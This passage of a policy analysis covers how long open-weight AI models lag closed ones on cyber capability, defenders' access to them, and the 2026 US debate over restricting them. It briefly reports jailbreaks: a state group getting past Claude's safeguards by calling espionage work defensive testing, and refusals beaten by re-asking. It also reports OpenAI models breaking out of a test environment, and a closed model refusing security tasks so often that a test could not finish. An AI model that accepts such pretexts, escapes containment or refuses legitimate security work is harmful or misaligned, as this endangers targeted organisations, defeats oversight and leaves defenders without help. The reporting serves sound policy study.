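Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best weights. It could suddenly grow if China restricted their release or Moonshot AI changed its strategy, and a better training method could shorten it. Defenders should plan for the short end of the range, because preparing three months too early does much less harm than preparing three months too late.

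#### Whether defenders can use the closed model

Anthropic reserved Mythos 5's cyber capabilities for approved organisations, so many defenders couldn't use them. The table shows the number of days between a defender's first access and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

| Defender | First access to this level of cyber capability | Days before the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at launch | June 9, through Mythos 5 | 148, including up to 18 full days without the model |
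| Approved when Mythos 5 returned | July 1, through Mythos 5 | 126 |
| Never approved | October 23, through Moonshot AI's hosted service | 12 |

A small hospital in the last group would have had almost no time to prepare, even though the lag is about five months by AISI's method. The hospital might have benefited indirectly if approved companies had used Mythos 5 to fix the software it runs. Fable 5 was not a full substitute for Mythos 5 because its safeguards blocked or limited much of this work.

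Even approved defenders can lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June withdrawal showed how quickly the US could cut off its allies. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge.

Organisations preparing for AI-run attacks can fix some weaknesses without a frontier model such as Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski say the attacks seen so far exploited familiar ones, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They also suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than organisations can repair them. If so, more time helps only organisations with enough staff to use it.

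#### Whether the window starts at release

The public release date is the wrong starting point for defenders who got an earlier preview, as some did with Mythos Preview in April, and for those who never got access. A thief could also steal an internal model's weights before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

The end of the window is uncertain too, since attackers don't have to wait for open weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group got past the safeguards by telling the model that the work was defensive testing.

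This case also shows the advantage of hosted access. Anthropic ran the model, so it could detect the campaign, but a developer can't monitor a copy on an attacker's own computers. Defenders lose this monitoring once the weights are public, and it may matter more than the safeguards.

### Whom withholding delays

Keeping a model closed delays only those who can't get a similar one elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency may be able to steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or copy a hosted model's abilities, while a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. Withholding could therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

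The paper assumes that each group finds a substitute at random, at an average rate of λ times a year. The share of the group that still has no substitute after *t* years, and so gains from immediate release, is:

*share still waiting = e^(−λ × t)*

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average (λ = 0.95) and defenders about 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). After one year, 39% of these attackers would still be waiting, compared with 50% of defenders. Immediate release would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of these attackers.

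But release would help opportunistic attackers most. They have little chance of finding a substitute, so almost all of them would gain. This is why Commey stresses that the result doesn't by itself favour publication. Publishing was the best policy under some combinations of assumptions and controlled access under others.

The model can also test a compromise in which selected defenders get early access before publication. The head start works only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ times a year and publication comes after τ years, the chance of success is:

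*chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))*

With a five-month head start and Commey's rate for sophisticated attackers, defenders who need three months on average would succeed 71% of the time, compared with only 29% for those who need a year. Speeding up deployment could therefore be as valuable as a longer delay.

The baseline rates are assumed, and AISI's results suggest that substitutes arrive faster. If both groups waited 5.5 months on average, the middle of AISI's range, only 11% of either group would still be waiting after a year. A single developer would then achieve little in the long run by withholding its model. A law that stopped every developer from publishing could achieve more, because substitutes would no longer arrive at that rate.

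Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But the most likely substitute is another company's open-weight model, which both groups get on the same day. Any advantage for sophisticated attackers would then have to come from theft, intermediaries or copying. Reliable figures on how often these methods succeed would help settle the question more than a more elaborate model would.

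### The 2026 dispute over restrictions

In September 2026 Mozilla reported that Washington had recently debated a ban and decided against it. The argument continued, partly because people who want restrictions have different aims. Some want to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, while others want to stop American companies from relying on Chinese models.

#### SaferAI and Hugging Face

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, The Next Web reports. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

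Other tests support the finding on safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. The nonprofit Far.ai also found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their developers can fix such flaws after release.

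These tests measure what a model will attempt, not how much harm criminals do with it. To show that open weights increase real attacks, researchers would need to identify which models attackers used and estimate whether a closed model or ordinary hacking tools would have worked as well. The incident data for this will be scarce because nobody monitors private copies.

Hugging Face argues that defenders need open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack could stop millions more, which Papadatos called overstated.

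A model that refuses security work can hinder defenders as well as attackers, as SaferAI's unfinished test of Opus 4.7 illustrates. An open-weight model also lets a company investigate an attack without sending sensitive data to an outside provider. But Hugging Face is only one case, and it has expertise that a typical hospital lacks. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, just as Anthropic and OpenAI benefit commercially when customers can't download a rival's model.

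Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, has since taken a position between the two sides. In the framework it wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protection later. They acknowledge that nobody has yet set specific limits for open-weight models.

#### The House committee chairs

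On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

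The case for acting early is that many products may come to depend on the same few models, so a hidden flaw in one model could spread to every product built on it. Mozilla's figures support the concern about dependence. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But OpenRouter covers only part of the market, so the figures don't show how much sensitive infrastructure uses Chinese models.

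The security risk depends on how a company uses the model. If it uses Moonshot AI's API, it sends its data to a Chinese company. If it runs the weights on its own servers, the data can stay there, and the remaining concern is a hidden flaw or bias in the model. A procurement rule should treat these cases separately. It should also specify whether an American company's fine-tuned version of a Chinese model still counts as Chinese, perhaps by borrowing the EU's one-third rule.

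Some companies could also replace the models more easily than others. A company that uses a hosted model can often switch to another and repeat its tests, while one that has fine-tuned its own copy would also have to fine-tune the replacement. American alternatives exist but are weaker. Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's comparison, so a contractor that had to switch in December 2026 would have lost some capability.

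Barring Chinese models from federal work would do little about the misuse that worries SaferAI, because criminals could still download them. Building up American open models would also do little, because American developers can't recall weights they have released either.
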